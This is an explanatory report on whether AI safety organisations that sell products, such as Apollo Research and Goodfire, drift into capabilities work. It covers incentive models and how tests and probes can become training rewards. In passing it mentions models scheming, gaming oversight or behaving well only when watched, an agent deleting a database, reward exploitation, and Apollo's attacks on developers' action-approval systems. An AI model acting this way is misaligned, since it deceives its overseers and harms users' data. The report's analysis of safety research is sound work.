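# Whether AI safety organisations that sell products become capabilities companies, and how their incentives differ from those of evaluators and auditors

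## What counts as a safety organisation, an evaluator and a capabilities company

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Much of this work happens in small organisations outside the large AI companies. Some of these organisations rely on donations and government money. Others sell tests of AI models, software that monitors AI systems, or tools for looking inside a model. A few sell AI models. Critics of selling argue that revenue, investors and competition pull an organisation towards whatever customers will buy, and that customers mostly want more capable AI.

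Apollo Research and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) do similar work, but only Apollo has become a company. Founded in 2023, Apollo tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In January 2026 it left the non-profit that had housed it and became a company with a product team. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it did not think a non-profit could meet the demand for its work at scale. METR, which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, remained a non-profit funded by donations. Both have worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their choices raise the questions of whether Apollo has taken a step towards becoming the kind of company it set out to examine, and whether METR's refusal of money from AI companies makes its judgements of them more reliable.

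### Purpose, activity and role

In this report, a safety organisation is one whose stated main purpose is to reduce serious risks from advanced AI, whatever its legal form. A capabilities company is one whose main activity is making AI systems more capable, or selling what others need to do so. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable models of the day. An evaluator is an outside body that tests models or reviews a developer's claims about risk, with or without a formal mandate. An auditor checks a company against a set standard and issues a finding that others rely on.

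An organisation can fit several of these descriptions at once, because "safety organisation" refers to its stated purpose, "capabilities company" to the work its staff do, and "evaluator" to its relationship with another organisation.

Anthropic is the obvious example of an organisation that fits more than one of these categories. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it committed itself to a "Company Purpose" of developing advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, but said it could not assure investors that it would achieve this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A generous reader could call that a safety purpose, but Anthropic's activities make it a capabilities company on any reading. It also acted as an evaluator in early summer 2025, when it and OpenAI each ran their own misalignment tests on the other's public models and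 published the results in parallel, as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes.

The overlap matters because an organisation can keep the same stated purpose on its website for years while its activities change. Readers therefore can't infer an organisation's effects from the fact that it is called a safety organisation.

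People often use "evaluator" and "auditor" interchangeably, and METR has had to correct them. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement in which METR described its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots that lacked the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought third-party evaluators should have. METR has since published independent reviews of developers' risk assessments, but an auditor also needs a standard to audit against. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. On the strict definition, neither METR nor Apollo is yet an auditor of AI models.

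### Four organisations compared

The table draws on what METR publishes about its funding, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced a $150 million investment. For Anthropic's finances, it uses Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Goodfire is a San Francisco company that works on interpretability. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model in order to explain, check or change its behaviour.

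| Organisation | Legal form | What it sells | Who pays | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Nothing to AI developers; a small technical-assistance contract with the European AI Office | Foundations, individual donors, UK AISI | Frontier developers, for access to models and free use of them |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Evaluations; Watcher, a tool that monitors and blocks the actions of AI coding agents | Clients, start-up investors and, in part, philanthropists | Frontier developers, for access; companies that run coding agents |
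| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | A platform for understanding, training and monitoring models | Customers and venture capital investors | Organisations willing to open their models to it, such as the Arc Institute |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, on the Nasdaq since November 2026 | Subscriptions to its Claude models and paid use of them | Customers and shareholders | Chip makers and cloud companies, for computing power |

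The last two columns come closest to overlapping at Anthropic. Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers, which Anthropic did not name, supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or sell computing, bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the listing.

METR tries to keep payment separate from its cooperation with AI companies. It takes no money from them, but it does accept significant quantities of free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. Anthropic, a frontier developer, became a part-owner of Goodfire when it joined the company's $50 million funding round in 2025. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the investment a bet on one of the best routes to understandable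 and steerable AI.

### What each legal form lets funders demand

A non-profit has no owners, so nobody can sell a stake in it, and any surplus goes back into its purpose. Donors can attach conditions to a grant or decline to renew it, which gives them some control, though less than owners would have. After eighteen months as a non-profit, Apollo Research (2024) was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

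A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that lets a young project operate under its legal status. It receives donations on the project's behalf and usually handles the payroll and accounts, for a fee. This suits a group without charitable status of its own, which can take a while to get. Luthien, another AI safety non-profit, was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it would be tax-deductible when it announced its own conversion into a company. A project that leaves its sponsor has to separate its affairs from the sponsor's. Apollo, for example, hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, then bought it from the non-profit at that price.

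Venture capital funds invest in young companies in exchange for shares. They expect many of these companies to fail, so they need the survivors to grow many times over, and they collect their returns when a company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Investors in Goodfire's latest round valued the company at $1.25 billion, so they do well only if it becomes worth much more. Such investors commonly negotiate board seats and a veto over some decisions. Large ones can also demand that an organisation change its structure. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 was to turn into debt unless OpenAI converted into a more conventional for-profit business with no cap on profits. Small funders can have a similar influence. Luthien said it converted to a for-profit partly because it had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme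 that requires that structure.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. It can issue shares and take venture capital like any other company. OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*, that the form would let it raise capital on "conventional terms". The News International's *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation* notes that the law only requires the board to balance mission and profit, and doesn't guarantee that the mission comes first. A PBC's directors can therefore legally turn down profitable work, but the corporate form doesn't require them to.

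Some companies therefore add their own restraints. Apollo has reserved one of its three current board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo is the first such director. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat on the same terms.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees gain nothing financially from the share it holds, elects four of the seven directors. But according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust can appoint or remove its fourth director only with the consent of a board committee, which the founders will probably control. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees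 together can overrule the trust.

Outside shareholders can demand very little of Anthropic by voting, but the company has to keep selling to meet its contracts, whoever elects its board. The Tech Portal puts its purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months.

### Signs of drift

Drift here means a lasting shift of staff, money and decisions from an organisation's stated safety purpose towards capabilities work. Outsiders cannot see intentions, and insiders may not notice the drift, so the useful signs are those an outsider could check.

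One measure is the share of staff who work on safety. Apollo's team page lists people under headings that include science, governance, and monitoring and product. This allows only a rough count, because most of the researchers and engineers have the same title and the monitoring team does both research and product development. For a large company, the public figure may be only a total, such as the roughly 5,300 employees that thezvi found in Anthropic's filing. A trend over several years, counted the same way each time, would be more informative than any single figure.

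Sources of revenue are more informative but harder to find out. US charities have to publish an annual tax return, although a fiscal sponsor's return combines its projects' finances with its own. Private US companies don't have to publish their accounts. Anthropic fully disclosed its finances for the first time in October 2026, as it prepared to go public. When a charity becomes a private company, outsiders can therefore lose one of the better signs of drift when they most want to see it.

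The definition of a capabilities company covers selling what others need to make AI more capable, so whether an organisation fits it depends partly on what it sells to frontier developers. Selling an outside test of a finished model is far from this, while selling a tool for training models is closer. Goodfire wrote in its funding announcement that it was beginning to put more effort into training, and invited organisations interested in custom frontier models to get in touch. Its main example was a method that halved a model's hallucinations (confident false statements), which one could fairly describe as a safety improvement or as a better product.

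Goodfire and Apollo Research have both changed how they describe their missions. In August 2024 Goodfire said it was advancing humanity's understanding of AI and aiming to "mitigate catastrophic risks". By 2025 its mission was to understand and thoughtfully design superintelligent AI, and in 2026 it was to build "the next generation of safe and powerful AI". The verb has moved from understanding to designing to building, and the mission sentence no longer mentions catastrophic risks. Apollo's wording has changed less. In November 2025 it aimed to reduce or prevent the development of AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks; a year later its goal was to secure frontier AI systems, from development through to deployment and governance. These changes deserve some weight, but not much, because an organisation can easily reword its mission without changing its work, and Goodfire still calls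 alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, non-negotiable.

Dropped commitments are stronger evidence, because the organisation wrote down beforehand what it would and would not do. They are stronger still when the commitment was specific. Apollo has promised never to accept payment that depends on the outcome of an evaluation, so a single contract could show that it had broken the promise. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it tries to mitigate catastrophic risks, which is compatible with almost anything it might do.

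None of these signs separates drift from a justified change of strategy, because organisations also abandon work when they learn it was the wrong work. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) seems to reflect a change of mind about the science. Apollo had made its name with evaluations for scheming, but it now ranked them second, behind basic research into how scheming arises. Its reason was that tests of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do. That argument is about risk, and its strength does not depend on whether Apollo has customers. Apollo also charges for evaluations, so the new ranking does not obviously favour its income.

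Watcher is harder to classify. Apollo gives safety reasons for building it, but also expects frontier AI safety to become a large market. Safety and profit could each justify building Watcher, so an outsider cannot tell from Apollo's stated reasons which was decisive. It would help to have evidence about transfer, the extent to which work for paying customers also reduces risks from much more capable future systems.

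### Changing the work and softening the report

Drift into capabilities work is mainly a risk for organisations that sell products. A company that sells monitoring software or interpretability tools may change its work slightly for each customer, without anyone being dishonest, until most of its staff are improving AI systems for AI developers.

Evaluators face a different danger, which is that they may soften their findings even while doing exactly the work they were founded to do. An evaluator might describe a bad result in milder words, or agree to leave out a test, because it wants another contract from the developer or access to the developer's next model. METR refuses payment, so it has no paid contract to lose, but a displeased developer could still withdraw METR's access and free tokens.

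It is also easier for outsiders to notice a change in an organisation's work than a softened report. A change of work shows up in job advertisements, product pages and investment announcements, while a reader could detect the softening only by seeing the evidence that the evaluator left out. Safeguards against one failure do little to prevent the other. An independent director can object to a new product line but will seldom see a draft test report, and a ban on tying an evaluator's pay to its results does not affect what a product team builds.

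Some critics object to evaluators for reasons that don't depend on the evaluators changing their work or softening their findings. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* names Apollo, METR and UK AISI as the leading examples of a project that ended up helping the AI companies. Even honest tests could help the companies if they made them look more responsible than they are.

Apollo Research is vulnerable to both failures because it develops Watcher for companies that run coding agents and also depends on frontier developers to give its evaluators access. In November 2026, it published an account of a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators spent four months examining training, evaluations and the internal use of models.

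## How selling products changes a safety organisation's priorities

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's co-founder and chief executive, has argued both against and for selling safety products. He first argued against it, in an online forum comment written before Apollo became a company. He wrote that investors, status and growth pull an organisation towards profit, and that these forces are much more tangible than any pulling it towards safety. An organisation might launch a product just to fund its research, then find it had to move talented people onto the product to survive.

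Hobbhahn's other example was an organisation that tests AI models. It starts with the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous, but only a few companies build them. Many more companies use ordinary models and would pay well for tests suited to their own applications. Hobbhahn also feared that people would easily justify each step as good for growth or hiring, sometimes correctly. The organisation would gain investors who had come for the product and employees who only wanted to ship it, which would make it harder to turn back. He still thought profitable safety work was possible, and advised founders to take money only from funders who fully accepted the mission.

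Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* (2026), which accompanied the announcement of Apollo's conversion, makes the opposing case. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can automate safety research, for example by competently running projects that would take an expert six months or longer. An AGI safety product makes such systems meaningfully safer and also turns a profit. He thinks such products exist in a few fields, including monitoring, interpretability, computer security and tools for running evaluations.

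Hobbhahn's argument assumes that work on commercial safety tools will transfer to later AI systems and to other safety problems. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems, so a tool that monitors today's coding agents should need only modest changes to monitor later ones. Better access controls would help both a bank that wants to stop an AI agent from leaking customers' data and a safety researcher who wants to stop an agent from scheming inside the company that built it. Hobbhahn calls the transfer assumption "load-bearing" and writes that people who reject it should not be convinced by his case. He also thinks that theoretical research and most governance work don't belong in companies, because nobody would buy the results.

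One reason he gives for becoming more optimistic is that, since late 2024, researchers have seen "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, and ordinary customers have started to run into some of them. He mentions an incident at Replit, a coding company, in which an AI agent deleted a database. Losing data this way gives a business a reason it didn't have in 2023 to pay for monitoring. This makes it more plausible that a safety company could find customers, but it doesn't show what the company would do if those customers wanted something other than safety.

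Hobbhahn also takes that problem seriously, and describes three ways a safety company could get "pulled sideways". A company that sells safety tests to frontier developers may find that they also want capability tests and reinforcement learning (RL) environments, the automatically scored tasks on which developers train models, and that these are more profitable. A company that builds safety monitors may find that customers will pay more to use them to analyse what their AI systems can do. A company that serves frontier developers may decide there are too few of them and turn to ordinary businesses, without a clear account of how the new work transfers.

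Hobbhahn says he worries about his own motivated reasoning. A founder can argue that selling RL environments will grow the company and so increase its safety budget, or that monitoring harmless errors teaches staff to build better monitors in general. Either argument could be true, but Hobbhahn thinks it is really hard to tell when it is.

### Why effort moves towards what customers reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding one task can damage another. It models an employer (the "principal") who wants a worker (the "agent") to do several things but can measure only some of them well. The paper's opening example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

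A simple version of the model has two tasks. Suppose a worker spends e₁ hours on a product and e₂ hours on safety research, and how burdensome the work is depends only on the total, e₁ + e₂. Expected pay rises by α₁ for each hour of product work and α₂ for each hour of safety work. Moving one hour from safety to the product changes expected pay by α₁ − α₂ and leaves the burden the same. If α₁ is larger than α₂, a worker who cares only about pay will spend every hour on the product.

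Raising α₂ until the two are equal would fix this, but it is expensive when the employer can measure safety only badly. The worker's pay then depends heavily on luck, and people who dislike risk want to be compensated for it. In the model this compensation is ½rα₂²σ², where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. As the error grows, the best value of α₂ shrinks towards zero. The employer should then reduce α₁ as well, and may do best to pay a fixed wage.

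This problem is acute for an AI safety company, which can count its users and sales every week but will have no record of a catastrophe that its research helped to prevent ten years later. Shares in the company make the problem worse by tying the wealth of founders and early staff to the measurable part of its work. Investors who expect fast growth in effect want a high α₁, the strength of the reward for measurable results, when a low one is optimal in the model.

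Holmstrom and Milgrom found two other remedies. An employer can forbid or restrict the competing activity, which is most useful when the main work is hard to measure. For a safety company, this might mean a written rule against selling RL environments. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to some people and the rest to others. Only the people with measurable jobs should have strong financial incentives. A separate product team follows this advice, although the organisation still has to decide how much money and how many new staff each team gets.

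The model also assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, but many people take jobs in AI safety because they are worried about AI. They will spend some time on safety research even if nobody rewards them for it. The model therefore predicts the direction of the pressure better than its size, which will depend partly on whom the company hires.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, but it shows which quantities matter. An organisation has N staff, each of whom produces one unit of safety a year by doing research. It moves p of them to a product. Each product worker then produces t units of safety through transfer, earns enough to fund g additional researchers, and does c units of harm by aiding capabilities. The organisation's yearly total is:

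Safety output = (N − p) + p(t + g − c)

Without the product, the total would be N. Each product worker gives up one unit of research, so the product helps only if t + g − c is greater than 1. The table shows an organisation with 20 staff, 10 of whom build the product.

| Situation | t | g | c | Safety output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No product | – | – | – | 20 |
| Weak transfer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 18 |
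| Strong transfer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 21 |
| Strong transfer, some help to capabilities | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 19 |
| Half the product work moves to ordinary businesses | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 18.5 |
| The same, but these businesses pay more | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 | 21.5 |

The last two rows show how a change of customers can affect the result. Suppose that t is 0.6 for work on frontier developers' problems and only 0.1 for work on the problems of ordinary businesses. If the product team divides its time equally between them, the average is 0.35, and the organisation produces less safety than it would have without a product. With g at 0.5 and no harm from capabilities, the team has to spend more than 80% of its time on frontier work for the product to increase the amount of safety the organisation produces. The share could fall below that without anyone abandoning the mission, simply because the company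 answered the enquiries it received.

If ordinary businesses pay better, the total can rise again, to 21.5 in the last row. But most of the benefit now comes from g, the research that the product pays for, and managers can change g whenever they like. If they spent the extra income on sales staff and g fell to 0.2, the total would drop to 15.5. Hobbhahn warned about this situation in his forum comment, where the product is only a way to subsidise research and the company keeps finding good reasons to spend the money on the product.

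Real values of t are much harder to find. Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is the most obvious candidate for high transfer, but adds that this "has not yet been verified in practice".

### What capital, feedback and growth can add

Product workers often would not have done research otherwise, although the example assumes they would. Someone who replied to Hobbhahn's forum comment pointed out that an organisation can ignore profit only if it has another source of funding, which most people who want to work on AI safety lack. Suppose donors will pay for only ten researchers, and investors will pay for ten product engineers to join them. The product then helps as long as t + g − c is greater than zero. Even with weak transfer, the organisation produces 18 units instead of 10.

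A lot therefore depends on whether investors' money brings in new people or draws existing researchers away from their work. I expect it does some of both, but the answer depends on each company's hiring. Outsiders can partly check this by looking at who joins the product team and where they worked before.

Hobbhahn wants capital mainly for scale. He expects that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027, and guesses that venture capital moves faster than philanthropy. Luthien similarly found that grants moved more slowly than the market it was trying to shape. But investors want a return, and automated research that nobody buys doesn't provide one. Hobbhahn accepts this, and suggests that philanthropists pay for scaling up pure research while private investors back work with a clear business case. Venture capital is therefore harder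 to get for the research than for the product that is supposed to support it.

Customers also provide information. A company that sells a monitor soon learns whether the monitor interrupts people too often or fails to stop an agent from deleting their files. *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, an essay from people at the consulting business AE, recommends that founders who can't tell whether they are making progress choose a smaller problem and let customers judge the results. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that this grounds a founder in society's perception of reality instead of in reality itself. That is a serious limitation for work on scheming, because a customer will notice a missing database but not a model that behaves well only because it has realised it is being watched.

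The same essay addresses the worry that safety organisations will get "frog-boiled" into capabilities work, drifting into it too gradually to notice. It argues that so many people already work on capabilities that a few safety start-ups would make no noticeable difference. This is a reasonable argument that c is small, but it doesn't show that t will stay high. In the worked example, if ten people work on a product that has no transfer and funds no research, the organisation loses ten units of safety even when c is zero.

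Hobbhahn and one of his readers disagreed about whether selling safety tools would speed up AI development. Below his post, the reader, who was thinking of building safety monitors, asked whether they would just make AI more reliable for businesses, which would then deploy more of it. Hobbhahn replied that good monitors could plausibly make AI applications more capable, but were unlikely to push the frontier, where hundreds of people already work full-time. The reader answered that more useful applications would still make developing the underlying models more profitable. One small company can hardly affect this today, but Hobbhahn hopes for a much bigger market, which he compares with computer security, at about 5–10% of the information technology market by his estimate. If businesses came to need safety tools before they would deploy AI agents, the makers of those tools would be helping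 developers to sell the agents.

Another reader thought that a start-up should first build whatever sells, then turn to safety a year later with more money and a larger team. Successful start-ups do often change direction, but the safety product would have to compete for staff with one that was already making money, in a company whose investors and employees had joined for the first product. AE, for example, described its consulting as mostly not alignment work yet, and hoped to move towards alignment, perhaps as demand for it grew. A company that waits for demand is still letting customers decide whether it works on alignment. A plan to switch to safety later would be more convincing if the founders committed in advance to a date and a research budget.

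Many of the people who argue for safety companies also stand to gain from them. Hobbhahn runs one, and AE used its essay to recruit consultants and to invite wealthy investors to hear about start-ups. Ralston argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety companies must become profitable because philanthropy and regulation won't be enough on their own. He also founded the Safe AI Fund (SAIF), which invests in such companies, including Apollo. These people may still be right, but their interests make their concessions more informative. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve existential threats from misaligned systems, which are the threats Apollo set out to reduce.

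### Customers compared with donors

Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people interested in AI safety, thinks founders should try running a non-profit first. In her view, donors distort an organisation's incentives slightly, while customers distort them massively. Customers mostly want their own problems solved, whereas donors usually want to improve the world, so an organisation that tries to please donors ends up following their judgement about how to do that.

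Woods is probably right that donors' aims are closer to those of a safety organisation. But donors also have trouble measuring safety, and may reward what they can see, such as publications or a confident proposal. She notes that only a handful of funders can support expensive research, and that a founder they dislike may have no option except a company. If those funders share a mistaken view about which research matters, the organisations that depend on them will tend to share it too. A company with many customers depends less on any one person's opinion.

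Donors also take up time, as Apollo's leaders found when it was a non-profit. Founders of companies spend time courting investors and customers instead, but a product that sells can eventually pay for itself. It remains unclear whether the difference between customers and donors is as large as Woods thinks, and she offers no data on it.

An organisation can also sell its work without taking on investors. In its first year, as a non-profit, Apollo Research developed deception evaluations under a contract with UK AISI and consulted for AI developers. Hobbhahn thinks a lot of good safety research could make money on a small scale without ever growing enough to interest investors, and that a non-profit or a small consultancy would suit it better. Such an organisation still has to please its clients, but it doesn't need to grow many times over. He would also like funders to pay for six months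 of exploration before a team chooses its legal form, after which the money would become either a donation or a shareholding.

### Apollo's conversion and its mission director

When Apollo Research converted in January 2026, it announced a seed round to pay for its product work. The venture fund 50Y led the round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not give the amount, but it said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, which should have allowed it to be selective. It described its investors as people who understood and supported its mission, the kind Hobbhahn had recommended in his forum comment. Keeping to that mission will be harder if Apollo needs a much larger sum from investors who care less about it.

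Apollo paid the non-profit for its intellectual property, so the non-profit received something in return for what its donors had funded. Apollo also planned to spend the non-profit's remaining money on the non-profit's mission, for example on the science of scheming. These steps protect past donations but do not limit what the new company may sell.

The main safeguard for the future is an independent board seat, which Apollo calls a "mission seat". It is held by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress. Apollo announced no veto for the seat. If the three directors decide by simple majority, Kokotajlo needs one ally to block a proposal. On a board of five, he would still hold the only mission seat and would need two allies. The second mission seat comes only with a sixth director. The two mission directors and one ally could then block a proposal by tying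 the vote at three each, because a tied proposal normally fails.

Boards also tend to vote on large matters, such as a sale of the company, a new funding round or the choice of chief executive. Hobbhahn's three routes begin with much smaller decisions, such as an engineer adding a feature that a customer asked for or a manager giving the next vacancy to the product team. By the time directors discuss a new line of business, customers may already be paying for an early version of it. Kokotajlo can ask awkward questions before then, and he could resign in public, which would embarrass a company that appointed him to vouch for its mission. But he has to rely on Apollo's managers for much of what he knows.

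It also matters who can appoint and remove a mission director. Apollo has a director but did not state in its announcement who holds these powers. Luthien's charter provides for a director elected by an outside body, but the company has postponed the appointment with no deadline, and its founders hold shares with seven times the normal voting rights.

Apollo announced no list of products it would refuse to build. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests this is a significant gap, because a ban is most useful where good work is hard to measure. A list would also give Kokotajlo something definite to enforce. Apollo did set up a separate product arm, which follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on dividing the work, but the division is incomplete. Apollo's team page lists Hobbhahn under monitoring and product as well as leadership, so the person with the most influence over how the company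 divides its resources also works on the side that brings in customers.

### What Apollo has sold and published since

Apollo and the networking company Tailscale presented Watcher, Apollo's monitor for coding agents, in February 2026. According to Apollo Research (2026), it could then detect more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code. Apollo later made it free to anyone who signed up. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* describes how Watcher scores each action an agent takes, allows routine ones and blocks dangerous ones before they run. Watcher draws on research into more than forty kinds of failure and tens of thousands of records of real agents at work.

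Apollo Research has since said in a recruitment notice that many organisations use Watcher, but it gave no number and named no customers. Because the basic version is free, the number of users would be weak evidence of revenue anyway. The notice advertised four product jobs, including one for a forward deployed engineer, who typically helps customers install and adapt a product. None of Apollo's vacancies required a formal background in AI safety. People without one are less likely to have become safety researchers otherwise, so hiring them takes less talent away from the field. They may also care less about the mission, although that is hard to judge from a CV.

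Apollo has so far shown no public sign of taking the first of Hobbhahn's routes, into capability tests and RL environments. The second is harder to rule out, because Watcher also records and analyses everything an organisation's agents have done, and a customer could use the same records to get more work out of its agents. Apollo markets the recording and analysis for finding failures and keeping an audit trail. It also promises developers that they can keep working fast, but any monitor that slowed them down too much would lose its users.

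Apollo has moved some way along the third route, towards selling to ordinary businesses, as it said in January it would. It planned to start with companies at the frontier of building or using agents, then adapt its tools for a broader market. It now advertises protection against mostly familiar dangers, such as leaked passwords and code published by mistake. An agent can cause either without scheming, though a monitor that blocks such actions will do so whatever the agent's motive.

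Meanwhile, Apollo has kept working on frontier AI. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* lists five research publications on monitoring between May and October 2026 and two product announcements, both from the start of the year. For two of the five publications, Apollo attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to approve or block their own coding agents' actions. It found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system, which Apollo and OpenAI are working to fix. In October, Apollo said it would move away from such outside attacks and concentrate on evaluations from inside developers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, a question few ordinary businesses would pay to have answered.

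This publication record is evidence against the idea that selling a product quickly displaces safety research, but it covers less than a year, and Apollo had new money from investors for most of that time. The pressure to put sales ahead of research should be greater when that money runs low. A list of publications also leaves out most of a product team's work.

Apollo's own research gives some reason to doubt that Watcher will transfer well to more capable models. In May, Apollo predicted that misalignment would become harder to detect as models grew more aware of their situation, and that intensive training might teach them to game oversight. A monitor that works on today's careless agents could fail against a more capable one that is trying to evade it. Watcher may still help, because Apollo uses customer feedback to improve its monitors and says it will publish what it learns. Customers'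 privacy limits what it can share, though, since the most revealing examples may contain confidential code. Apollo could test transfer by running the same monitor on each new generation of models, including some trained to evade it, and publish how often it fails.

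## How safety tools and tests become ways to train stronger models

A safety organisation can also drift towards capabilities work while building the same kinds of tests or interpretability tools as before, if its customers or its own staff begin using them to train models. Outsiders could easily miss this, because the staff, methods and publications may look much the same. Hobbhahn described part of this risk when he warned that developers who buy safety tests may later ask for RL environments.

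### How a test becomes an RL environment

To test whether a model can repair software, an evaluator needs a set of broken programs, a workspace where the model can edit and run them, and a script that checks the repairs. The evaluator runs the model on each task and reports how many it solved, without changing the model.

A developer can use the same tasks, workspace and script for training. The model attempts a task several times, the script scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the better attempts more likely. One common method decides how hard to push by comparing each attempt with the others:

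Push = score of the attempt − average score of all attempts at the task

If the model solves a task in two of eight attempts, its average score is 0.25. Each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, so the model shifts towards whatever it did when it succeeded. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. The best training tasks are therefore the ones it solves only some of the time. Evaluators look for the same kind of task, because a test that every model passes, or that every model fails, can't be used to distinguish between models.

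To train a model, a developer usually needs many more tasks than an evaluator does. The scoring also has to be cheap to run and hard to cheat, since models in training tend to learn to exploit any flaw that gives bad work a high score. But someone who can write difficult, automatically scored tests already has most of the skills needed to build these training tasks.

The effect of training a model on a test depends on what the score rewards. Training on a software engineering test makes the model better at software engineering, but training on a safety test may make it safer or may only teach it to recognise the test and behave well during it. In either case, the developer can no longer use that safety test as an independent check.

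Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* explains that programming and mathematics suit this method because rewards can be computed quickly and reliably from the answers. Checking the facts in a biography takes an expert or a model that can search the web, and both are too slow and expensive to supply rewards at the scale training requires. A tool that detects errors quickly and cheaply would remove this obstacle.

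### How a detector becomes a reward

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To build a probe that detects false statements, researchers collect statements from the model, label them true or false, and fit the probe to predict the labels from the activations. The probe can then estimate how likely a new statement is to be false, using very little computation.

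A company could sell this probe as a monitor that warns users about doubtful claims. It could also have the model write several answers and use the probe to pick the best one. Neither use changes the model. But if the company uses the probe's estimate as a reward, the probe becomes a way to train the model, even though the probe may not have changed. Goodfire has used probes in all three ways.

### Goodfire's move into training

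Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, in a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* promised "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers" and described Ember, a platform for looking inside models and changing how they behave. B Capital led the company's $150 million round in February 2026. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among that round's investors, but it listed only some of them.

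Goodfire's mission statement shifted from understanding to building more gradually than its first and last versions suggest. In 2025, its *About Us* already called for "intentional design" and described the team as building "safer, more powerful foundation models". The May 2026 version is more modest in one respect, because it no longer mentions superintelligence.

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's co-founder and chief scientist, set out the new programme in February 2026 in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He described current training as guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. He wants interpretability tools to show what a model would learn from each piece of data, so that developers can choose what it learns during training.

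McGrath's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve its arithmetic and also turn it into a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire takes the gradient, g, which represents the change that the text would make to the model. It compares this with directions inside the model that stand for known concepts. For a concept with direction f and activation a, the score is:

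Effect on the concept = average over the text of a × (f · g)

The product f · g is large when the gradient points along the concept's direction. Developers can use the scores to list what the model is about to learn, such as addition and pirate speech. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the model still learns pirate speech another way. McGrath wrote that other algorithms do work, but he didn't describe Goodfire's own.

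A tool like this could stop a model from picking up dangerous habits that nobody noticed in the data. McGrath also expects it to let models learn from fewer examples and to give "a dramatically better return to scale" on the computing power developers use. That would help anyone who wants a more capable model, whether or not they care about the safety benefits. McGrath denied that Goodfire is trying to build a general superintelligence, and said its goal is to extract scientific knowledge from specialised models. Other companies could still use its methods to train general models.

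### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire first demonstrated intentional design on Gemma-3-12B-IT, a fairly small open model from Google. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Goodfire's article of the same name, used about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, checked Gemma's claims using web search, and the researchers used the resulting labels to train one probe that finds factual claims and another that estimates whether each is false.

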